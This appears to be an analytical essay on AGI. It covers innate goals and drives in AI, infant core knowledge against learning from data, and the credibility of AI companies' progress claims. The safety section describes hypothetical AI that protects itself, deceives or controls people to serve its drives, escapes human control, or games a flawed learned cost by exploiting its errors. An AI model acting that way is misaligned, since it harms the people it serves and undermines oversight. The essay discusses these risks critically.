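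Their definition of intelligence also leaves room for goals from outside. They begin with a saying that they attribute to William James, that intelligence is "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". A system can meet that standard whoever chose the goal. They then extend the definition to include inventing new goals and solving new kinds of problems, and they rate a system lower on this if a designer must keep supplying its objectives. Under the extended definition, a system does need some ability to generate its own goals, but only by definition. (Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that plans to work in biologically inspired AI, which the paper discloses.)

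In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) suggest that relying on outside goals may limit creativity. They cite research showing that people tend to be more creative when a task interests them for its own sake and when they discover a problem themselves rather than being given it. Language-model agents have no such interest and work only on external inputs. Franceschelli and Musolesi still credit these agents with valuable, novel and surprising results, including a new formula in theoretical physics. They doubt that agents can yet transform a whole field, partly because of how language models generate text, so lack of motivation may not be the main obstacle.

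### Goals from outside and drives that arise as means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If he is right, a general system would not need human values or any other particular set. A user could supply its goal, though the thesis does not imply that a system could do without goals altogether.

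A supplied goal can also produce some of the motives that people regard as natural. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities, because these things help with almost any goal. For example, a robot that has a parcel to deliver has a reason to avoid a cliff even if it doesn't fear death. Learning can arise in the same way, as when the bookkeeping system looked up a tax code because it would need it again.

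A drive that arises as a means to a goal can operate at different times from an innate one. Suppose the delivery robot earns one point per parcel. Recharging takes as long as one delivery, and if the robot doesn't recharge, there is a 30% chance that it will break down before delivering anything more. When it has time for ten more deliveries that day, its expected score is 7 points if it carries on and 9 if it recharges, so it recharges. When it has time for only two, its expected score is 1.4 points if it carries on and 1 if it recharges, so it carries on. A robot with built-in hunger might recharge in both cases. The owner may prefer that, because she will want to use the robot tomorrow and its goal covers only today's deliveries.

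Pursuing something as a means to a goal also requires knowledge. The robot has to know that a flat battery will stop it, but the mouse runs from the bird without knowing what birds do. Byrnes points out that inborn reactions are useful when a behaviour matters from birth or when a single mistake would be fatal. He makes a similar argument for inborn curiosity, since a system that knows nothing can't yet have learned that exploring is useful.

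A disadvantage of innate drives is that they persist when they no longer serve a purpose. People crave sugar even when they have plenty to eat. By contrast, a system that protected its battery only as a means to other goals could stop doing so as soon as its owner installed a permanent power supply.

Drives that a system develops as means to its goals could serve many of the same purposes as innate ones if the system is a model that has already learned from human writing that batteries run out and that research is often useful. They are less likely to be enough for a machine that starts with no knowledge, or for one whose goals end long before its owner's do. In the second case, the owner could instead give the system a longer-term goal, such as keeping a delivery service running all year.

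### Whether built-in motives would be safe

Byrnes's main objection to LeCun's proposal is that a machine with its own motives may not serve the people who use it. An AI that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. One that wants to avoid pain has a reason to control anyone who might cause it, and a curious one may want more freedom than its owners would allow. A capable enough machine might deceive people to get what it wants.

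Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out would not be enough, because Omohundro's argument applies to nearly any strong goal, including a useful one such as designing solar cells. He also rejects the comparison to people, who feel hunger and pain and still make good employees, because people also have innate social motives, and kind treatment doesn't reliably make a sociopath kind.

LeCun wants to include social motives, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to build them. Byrnes imagines an attempt in which people rate video clips for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. A powerful AI could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they thanked it. It might also discover that the network gives wrongly high scores to footage with certain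 odd textures, and watch that footage endlessly.

The actor's search for low-cost plans makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the critic correctly estimates a cost of 10 for each of 999 ordinary plans, but estimates a cost of 2 for a harmful plan whose real cost is 50. The actor will choose the harmful plan. Even a very accurate critic can therefore lead to bad decisions if the system considers enough options.

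Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the details. LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive a processed description of the world from the perception module rather than raw video. That might make it harder to fool with odd textures, but if the perception module keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed, the signal that once represented "a person is in pain" may come to represent something else. The brainstem avoids this problem because the genome gives it its own detectors, which are reliable but crude.

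One could also reply that LeCun wrote an early sketch and left many details for later. Byrnes answers that anyone planning to create a new intelligent species should work out how to make it care about people before doing the rest. His answer is persuasive for the kind of machine he has in mind, which can invent technology and act freely in the world. A delivery robot that dislikes a low battery is much less worrying, since it can do little except drive to a charger.

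*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* examines a possible starting point for built-in concern. In one condition, a simulated agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. Observing a need does not by itself create a reason to help, but a designer could add the partner's drive, meaning its distance from a set point, to the agent's own. Suppose the agent's energy is 80, its partner's is 60, and both have a set point of 100. Eating a 30-unit meal would give the agent a reward of 10. If its partner's drive counted half as much as its own, the agent would give the meal away, because the reward for doing so would be 15. This works in a simulation because the program has access to the partner's exact energy level. A machine would have to infer a person's needs from what it could see and hear, so its detector could again be fooled.

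LeCun and Shkolnikov differ on how much of the drive should stay fixed. LeCun would freeze the intrinsic cost to prevent drift. Shkolnikov would let the drive adapt but keep hard limits and permissions outside it. The system could then change what it attempted, but not what other software allowed it to do. In his first Petri-dish experiment, the controllers found a strategy he had not intended, which shows why limits would be necessary. He also warns that a system could learn to break a safety rule if doing so helped it persist, and that bad habits could carry over from one task to the next. This is a particular drawback of built-in motives, because a motive such as hunger keeps returning after an assignment has ended.

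Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two kinds of motivation with different risks. Rewarding a system for exploring unfamiliar solutions can help it solve a user's problem. A system with a genuine interest of its own might choose tasks that it enjoyed but nobody needed, and it could escape human control. They favour making AI's output more original without trying to reproduce human motivation in full.

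### Capable AI without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2025 that researchers build AI with no goals of its own. His "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help people do research. It could also estimate how likely another AI system's plan was to cause harm, and separate software would block the plan if the estimate were too high.

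If the design worked, it would be strong evidence that a system can understand the world without caring about it. It would also avoid the need to write a safe intrinsic cost. But its main safety benefit depends on accurately estimating harm in situations nobody has seen before, which is similar to the problem Byrnes identifies in LeCun's critic.

Another objection is that people can easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. A program could repeatedly prompt the model for the action most likely to increase a company's profits, carry out that action and report the result back. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the model would still have no goal of its own. Companies have a strong incentive to build such systems, because customers will pay for finished work as well as advice. Bengio's proposal therefore needs both a safe design and rules about how people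 use the model.

Whether Scientist AI could count as AGI depends on the definition. It might score well on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, because none of them is a motivation. It would probably not qualify under OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems, unless someone ran it inside software that supplied the goals.

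## Inborn knowledge versus learning from data

Babies may be born with some knowledge as well as hunger and curiosity. If that knowledge is why they learn so much from so little experience, engineers may have to build something like it into a general system. Alternatively, a machine may be able to start with almost no knowledge and learn the rest from data.

### What infants seem to know

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) that children learn quickly because they start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with objects, places, number, agents, social beings and the forms of things. Kinzler and Spelke had earlier counted four systems, for objects, agents, number and space, and saw hints of a fifth.

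Core knowledge is general and unconscious. An infant seems to expect a cup to hold together, move along a continuous path and not pass through a table, even though she doesn't know what the cup is for.

Infants' knowledge of objects also has odd gaps. In one experiment, ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a child's shoe come out from behind a screen in turn, never both at once. When the researchers took the screen away, the infants seemed no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but they evidently keep track of objects by location and movement.

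The other systems are similarly narrow. Disoriented toddlers use a room's shape to look for a hidden toy and ignore a brightly coloured wall, as rats do. Newborns can match 4 or 12 sounds to a picture with the same number of objects, but fail when the choice is between 4 and 8. According to Scientific American, infants can tell 8 disks from 16 by six months, but not 8 from 12.

Three-month-olds have expectations about what people do. They watched a hand reach over a barrier to touch an object, which then lit up. After the researchers removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout path, as though they expected it to go straight to the object.

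### How looking-time experiments work

Most of this evidence comes from timing how long infants look at things. Researchers might repeatedly show an infant a ball rolling along a platform until she loses interest. They then change the platform and show her two new events. In one, the ball rolls along the new platform, and in the other, it rolls off the end and hovers in the air. Both events look new, but only the second should surprise an infant who expects unsupported objects to fall.

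*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of how long infants look at expected and unexpected events, with 1,899 infants in total. On average, infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but expected event than at an old one, and 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at the new but expected one. The effect of surprise was 0.29 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in looking times.

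Kunin and colleagues found evidence that infants don't look longer at surprising events only because the picture has changed, as critics had suspected. Different factors predicted the responses to surprise and to visual change. Infants who had lost more interest in the first event reacted more strongly to a visual change, but not to a surprise. The surprise effect may still be somewhat exaggerated, since one of two statistical checks suggested that some studies with weak results went unpublished.

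Psychologists disagree about how far to trust the method. Paulus (2022) thinks they should abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as valid and reliable. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that an infant's longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

Some well-known results have also failed to replicate. In 1999, Gary Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti". When they then tested the infants on new syllables, 15 of 16 listened longer if the pattern changed. Marcus took this as evidence that infants can learn abstract rules that certain neural networks could not. But in *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 650 infants in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no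 effect.

The evidence that infants prefer a character who helps another is also mixed. A test in 37 laboratories did not find this preference, but *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports finding it in older infants by measuring where they looked instead of what they reached for. Spelke herself suspects that young infants may look at the helper because it made something interesting happen.

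Neither failure concerns the idea that objects are solid or need support. But the infants in the studies Kunin and colleagues pooled were 3 to 12 months old, and even a three-month-old has spent hundreds of hours watching things move. So the results show that the knowledge comes early, but not that it is inborn.

Animals provide better evidence of innateness because researchers can control what they see from birth. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised rats in the dark, then put them on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. A sheet of glass covered both drops. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Kittens raised in the dark took a few days to start avoiding it, although everything they had experienced on the glass suggested that the deep side was safe. Newly hatched chicks also show some of the object knowledge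 that infants have.

### The parts that DeepMind built into AlphaZero

The best-known evidence that a machine can do without inborn knowledge is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind described an earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, as starting "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate).

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replies that AlphaZero had a good deal built in. He treats any mind, natural or artificial, as the product of its innate algorithms, its innate ways of representing the world, its innate knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and almost no innate algorithms, but AlphaZero's programmers gave it all three.

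DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules, the layout of the board, and tree search, a procedure for exploring possible moves and replies and keeping statistics on which ones lead to wins. For Go, AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry, since a position means the same thing after a rotation. The researchers, rather than the program, chose to leave this procedure out for chess, where it would have done harm.

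The network also used convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over the board. A detector that covers 3 by 3 points fits in 289 places on a 19 by 19 Go board. With convolution, all 289 places share the same nine weights, so the network can recognize a pattern anywhere after learning it in one corner. Without convolution, it would need 2,601 weights and would have to learn the pattern separately in each place.

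Marcus contrasts AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which was given only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He guesses that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and that it failed. If he is right, the failure would show how much AlphaZero's extra structure mattered.

He is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, and he adds that no system could be. Every learner has to generalize beyond the examples it has seen, and its starting algorithm determines how it does so. The dispute is therefore about what to build in and how much.

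Marcus proposed ten innate traits, including representations of objects, places and paths, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. When the moderator of a 2017 debate asked Yann LeCun about the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's most famous work, on convolution, started from the premise that networks generalize better with some knowledge built in. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) recommends starting points similar to Marcus's but, Marcus says, avoids claiming that they must be innate.

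AlphaZero is weak support for Marcus's list. Tree search and convolution helped it win, but neither is a concept of objects or causes, and people presumably aren't born with a representation of a Go board. Marcus concedes that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that would help across many problems. He also noted that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game, but this criticism no longer applies to AI in general, since GPT-6 Astra did so repeatedly in ARC-AGI-3.

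His argument is stronger when a mistake could be fatal, and Byrnes argues for inborn reactions on the same grounds. A baby ibex on a cliff can't learn about falling by trial and error. Similarly, a robot's owner might prefer a robot that can already walk when it leaves the factory.

### The bitter lesson

The opposing view is at least as old as AI. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be simpler than writing one to imitate an adult's.

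In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power have won by a large margin. Researchers who want quick results build their own knowledge into programs because their computing power is limited. Then computing gets cheaper, and simpler methods overtake those programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

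Suppose built-in knowledge gives one program an advantage equal to ten times as much computing power. If the cost of computing halves every two years, another program with the same budget and no built-in knowledge will reach the first program's original level in under seven years. But the first program can also use the cheaper computing, and if it benefits equally, it will still be ahead. So Sutton's argument works only against built-in knowledge that stops being useful, or gets in the way, as computing power grows.

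Some built-in knowledge limits how much a program can gain from more computing power. In the 1970s, AI researchers interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing infections, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Such a program can't improve much with a faster computer, and it leaves out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Engineers also built in convolution and tree search, but a program with more computing power can use convolution in larger networks and run longer tree searches. AlphaZero uses both methods, so it fits Sutton's lesson as well as Marcus's.

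### Learning from experience instead of human data

A language model has few built-in concepts, but it gets an enormous amount of human knowledge from its training text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that relying on this knowledge is a limitation, because high-quality human data is running out and can't contain discoveries nobody has made. The paper proposes that future systems should learn mainly from what happens when they act.

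Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks whether each step of a proof is valid. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A thousand to one is an impressive ratio, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and reliably. A company that tries a new marketing plan may wait a year for the result and still not know whether the plan caused it. AlphaProof also needed the human proofs to get started.

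Silver and Sutton believe that the world offers plenty of signals a system could learn from, such as profits, exam results and heart rates. A human expert often judges whether a system's answer looks good, so the system can't discover anything the expert wouldn't appreciate. They would instead have people report what happens when they use the answer. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion beforehand.

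A single signal would be a poor guide to what a user wants, so they suggest a second network that chooses and combines signals. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might reward the system for improvements in her heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied she was. People would still set the goal, but the system would choose how to pursue it.

David Silver left DeepMind in 2026 to pursue the idea, and in April he raised more than $1 billion for a company called Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet. The systems that have come closest to general ability, however, combine both approaches.

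### Chollet's definition of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If a system that has read almost nothing gets the same test score as one that has read everything, he thinks the first is more intelligent.

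*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simplified form:

intelligence = speed of acquiring skill / (experience + knowledge + structural priors).

Structural priors are features of a system's design, such as convolution, that suit it to certain tasks. Suppose three systems learn to sort a firm's invoices, and all three reach 90% accuracy. In the table, the final score is a rough measure of skill acquired, and built-in knowledge is expressed as the number of training invoices it replaces.

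| System | Built-in knowledge | Training invoices | Final score | Score per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 90 |
| B | 0 | 100,000 | 90% | 0.9 |
| C | 99,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.9 |

Systems A and B have the same skill, but A acquired it with a hundredth of B's training. If the firm changed its invoices, A would probably adapt sooner. System C also learned from only 1,000 invoices, but its designers had already built in most of what it needed to know.

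The second column is hard to fill in in practice. Invoices are easy to count, but nobody knows how many of them a built-in table of tax codes is equivalent to. Chollet's full definition handles this with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. For a real system, one can usually only estimate that length.

In this formula, built-in knowledge counts against a system. Chollet says that a fair comparison with people requires a similar starting point, so ARC's games rely on notions such as objects and counting. He does not say that a general system must have core knowledge.

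The definition captures something that test scores miss, but it isn't the only reasonable one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. An experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new techniques may still reason brilliantly about a difficult case. An employer who needs invoices sorted may not care whether she gets system A or system B.

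### How much data children and machines use

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated web essay hosted by Wellesley College, deliberately overestimates how many words a child hears. It assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day over four years, or about 105 million words. The real number is probably 10 to 100 times smaller. The essay puts the training text of language models at billions of tokens. Even 10 billion tokens, much less than leading models now use, would be about 100 times the essay's estimate for the child.

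Transformer makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice before getting a licence, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads.

These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat. A four-year-old has also seen, touched and dropped things for thousands of hours, and a teenager has had 16 years of practice at judging distances and predicting what people will do. The machines also learn some skills that a four-year-old lacks, such as summarizing a contract, and Waymo may not have needed every mile to reach a teenager's standard. Still, these factors probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

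Inborn knowledge could explain part of how people learn language, but the genome limits how much of it they can inherit. The essay puts the genome's raw information at about 700 megabytes, compared with about 12 gigabytes for the weights of a small Llama model from Meta. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and it can't contain the vocabulary of any one language, because a baby can learn whichever language she hears. The author concludes that people inherit a way of learning language more than they inherit facts about it.

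That is a good argument against a large store of inborn facts, but a weak one against core knowledge, because a general principle can be short. The principle that objects don't pass through each other applies to millions of situations, much as the same nine weights can be applied across a whole Go board.

A more direct test would give a machine no more data than a child gets. The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, do roughly this by limiting entrants' training text to 100 million words. If a model learned good grammar from so little text, that would show that grammar doesn't require inborn rules. Failure would be weaker evidence that it does, since the model might have needed a better learning method or the ability to see and handle things.

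Other experiments have tested whether a model can learn the structure of its world without having it built in. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They reported that the model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal maps contained impossible routes. A model can therefore learn a usable picture of its world from sequences alone, though good predictions don't guarantee that it has done so.

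A standard language model has no built-in part for objects or agents. If Astra follows the usual design, it must have learned from data what it needed to know about objects to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, so inborn core knowledge is not necessary for solving them. Such knowledge might still be necessary for learning about objects as quickly as a baby does.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. An inborn interest in faces, for example, helps a baby but not a system that predicts how proteins fold.

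### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Defenders of language models can reply that comparing a model's training with one childhood is unfair, because a baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Pretraining might instead correspond to evolution, and the model's release to its birth. Everything in the model's weights would then count as innate, and the model would look like a fast learner because it can pick up a card game from one explanation.

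Comparing pretraining to evolution has some merit, because both are slow, resource-intensive processes that produce something ready to learn quickly. Marcus objects to the related claim that evolution is just learning on a longer timescale, because it stretches "learning" to cover any change, even the formation of rocks. But he also describes evolution as a way to build machinery that contains prior knowledge, and pretraining could be another way.

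Unlike pretraining, evolution has to pass everything through the genome, which has room for general principles and ways of learning. Pretraining stores knowledge directly in a model's weights, so the model can already know French, tax law and the plot of *Hamlet* when it is first used, whereas no baby is born with knowledge of this kind.

Pretraining also depends on people, because the text describes a world of objects, places and intentions that its writers already understood in those terms. Evolution worked without such text. Silver hopes to demonstrate that a machine could form the same concepts without human help, but a language model's success doesn't show this.

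Another difference is that a child's brain keeps changing after birth, when she learns most of what she will ever know, whereas a released model's weights are normally frozen.

Spelke describes how, before a mouse has seen anything, cells in its retina produce patterns of activity like those they will later produce when the mouse moves around and sees. The developing brain may use this activity to prepare for vision. Spelke suggests similar activity before birth might prepare babies for their first encounters with objects. If so, some "inborn" knowledge comes from a kind of training on data the body itself generates.

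Calling pretraining "evolution" makes no difference in the simplified version of Chollet's formula, because prior knowledge and experience are both in the denominator, and moving a trillion words from one to the other leaves the total the same. The label does affect comparisons that measure only learning after release, such as ARC-AGI-3, which leaves out both Astra's training and the human players' childhoods. Astra's result is good evidence that it can now learn a new game efficiently, but much weaker evidence of how efficiently it acquired that ability.

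## How far to believe companies about their own progress

Anyone can read ARC Prize's results or question its methods. But when Greg Brockman says he personally thinks OpenAI has reached AGI, he is asking people to rely on his judgement, which he formed with access to models and tests that outsiders have not seen. His statement is evidence only to the extent that he would have been less likely to make it if it were false, which depends partly on what his company stood to gain.

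### What the companies stand to gain

When Brockman made his claim, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed a draft registration document in June but had not decided when to list. It also needs a great deal of money. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and that it reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030.

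OpenAI soon made Astra part of its pitch to investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told investors growth had accelerated after Astra's launch, with revenue running at $50 billion a year. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, anything that makes investors value the company 1% more highly adds $12.5 billion on paper.

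Toby Walsh, an AI scientist, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He may be overstating how much the word matters to investors, since the pitch Reuters described was about revenue, usage and prices. Shortly before Brockman's claim, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it achieved would have no significance.

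The personal stakes of Anthropic's founders are public. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, a sale worth about $81 billion that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10%, worth roughly $150 billion at that price. When the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, the founders gained about $26 billion on paper. But existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of the shares on offer, so insiders kept almost everything they had and would also lose money if investors later saw through an exaggeration.

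Money can also influence what executives sincerely believe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, while its revenue is running at about $81 billion a year. The commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate, so they make sense only if demand for AI keeps growing quickly. People who doubted that growth would be unlikely to sign such contracts, or to rise to the top of a company that did.

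Nvidia's interest is simpler, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips and is buying more. TechSpot headlined its article *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia benefits whenever any AI company decides that more computing power is worth buying, so Huang does not need OpenAI to beat its rivals. He also presumably knows less about Astra than Brockman does.

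Huang's March claim was much weaker than it first sounded. The successful business he had in mind could be an app that becomes popular for a while and then "kind of dies away", according to R&D World. He gave 100,000 such AI agents a 0% chance of building a company like Nvidia.

Critics of language models have interests too. David Silver raised more than $1 billion for a company based on the idea that AI should learn from experience instead of human text, so he benefits if investors expect language models to stall. Gary Marcus has staked his reputation on the limits of language models. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong.

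### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI used to have a contractual reason to declare AGI. Microsoft has been its partner since 2019 and licenses its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to that technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave Microsoft a reason to deny that AGI had arrived, so the two companies needed a definition they could both apply.

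The Information reported in 2024 that, under an agreement made the year before, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* notes that OpenAI was far from that, with an expected loss of about $5 billion in 2024. A profit threshold is easier to apply than OpenAI's charter, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program that sold advertising extremely well might meet it, while a system that could do any human job might fall short if competitors offered something similar at a low price.

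The companies have since changed the terms twice.

| Agreement | How the companies would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its rights to OpenAI's research methods (which would end in 2030 anyway) |
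| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Not the revenue share, which now runs through 2030 regardless |

The October terms also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration of AGI than before (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

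Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone. Their reading is reasonable, but the announcement doesn't mention AGI or explain what happened to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods.

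The contract therefore gives little reason to be suspicious of Brockman's September remarks, since declaring AGI would no longer have released OpenAI from its payments. But the change also made such statements less consequential. Under the October 2025 terms, a panel of experts would have had to verify a formal declaration, but nobody had to examine Brockman's remarks to reporters, which committed OpenAI to nothing.

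### Forecasts and their outcomes

A good forecasting record would be a reason to trust someone despite a conflict of interest. That record is easy to measure if the forecaster gives probabilities. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. Dwarkesh Patel's 50/50 bet that AI will learn office jobs as easily as people do by 2032 will score 0.25 either way. Brockman's estimate in April that the technology was "70 to 80% there" can't be scored, because it describes how far the technology has come, not the probability of an event.

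Other forecasts vary in how easily anyone could mark them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, before GPT-5's release | GPT-5 will be underwhelming | 2025 | None specified |
| Brockman, April 2026 | AGI "within the next couple years" | About spring 2028 | AI can do almost any intellectual task on a computer |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI may be able to direct a large group of agents in seizing control of the whole internet | Between March and September 2027 | Unclear, since the capability could exist without anyone using it |
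| Altman, December 2026 | What people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" | End of 2027 | None specified |

The first two come from R&D World. Amodei's warning appears in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* and Altman's prediction in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Brockman's forecast is the most useful because he explained what he meant. He expected AI's abilities to remain uneven, but even the weakest to be good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By that standard, his September announcement looks premature, because Astra did much worse on office tasks than on puzzles and mathematics. He may still prove right by spring 2028.

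So far, only the forecast about GPT-5 can be checked. OpenAI presented that model as having doctoral-level intelligence, and critics mocked the description, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. Marcus deserves some credit for predicting the disappointment, since GPT-5 fell short of what Altman had led people to expect. But it was still a considerable advance on GPT-4, scoring about twice as high on the ten-ability scale that Marcus helped to write.

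Marcus's broader argument is harder to judge. In 2022 he argued that scaling (training with more data and computing power) was an observed trend, not a law of nature, and that it would not solve AI's core problems. AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and better harnesses as well as scaling, so both sides can claim that later progress supports them. R&D World adds that Rich Sutton has "publicly reversed course" and praised Marcus for identifying the limits of language models. "Reversed" seems too strong, since Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* had already warned against relying on human knowledge. He and Marcus agree that language models are not enough, but disagree about whether engineers should build in more knowledge, as Marcus wants, or less.

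People with no model to sell have made mistakes in the other direction. ARC Prize, for example, wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines at its games. A few striking errors by either side don't show how reliable its predictions are, though. A fair comparison would require collecting all of each person's predictions over some period, including the dull ones, before checking how they turned out.

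### Unreleased models and the Riemann proof

The best reason to listen to AI companies is that they see their models first. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the discovery came late on 15 November and that he messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce it. For several days, a few people had strong evidence about the model that almost nobody else could have known about.

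The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The announcement came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, but it could still affect the value of shares held by founders and employees.

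None of this affects whether the proof is correct, because Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can confirm that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone has to check separately that this statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times expected the review to take weeks.

The organization that promotes Lean and the one that runs Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, took a day to certify both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib. Several proof checkers then checked an exported copy, which protected them from any malicious code in the 17 million lines he had released. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but not the more general version that he also says he proved.

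It also doesn't establish how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. His account is plausible, and it flatters his employer more than himself. But nobody outside the company has confirmed how much guidance Claude needed, how many attempts failed or how much computing the proof took, all of which matter a great deal to a claim about AI, although they don't affect whether the result about prime numbers is true.

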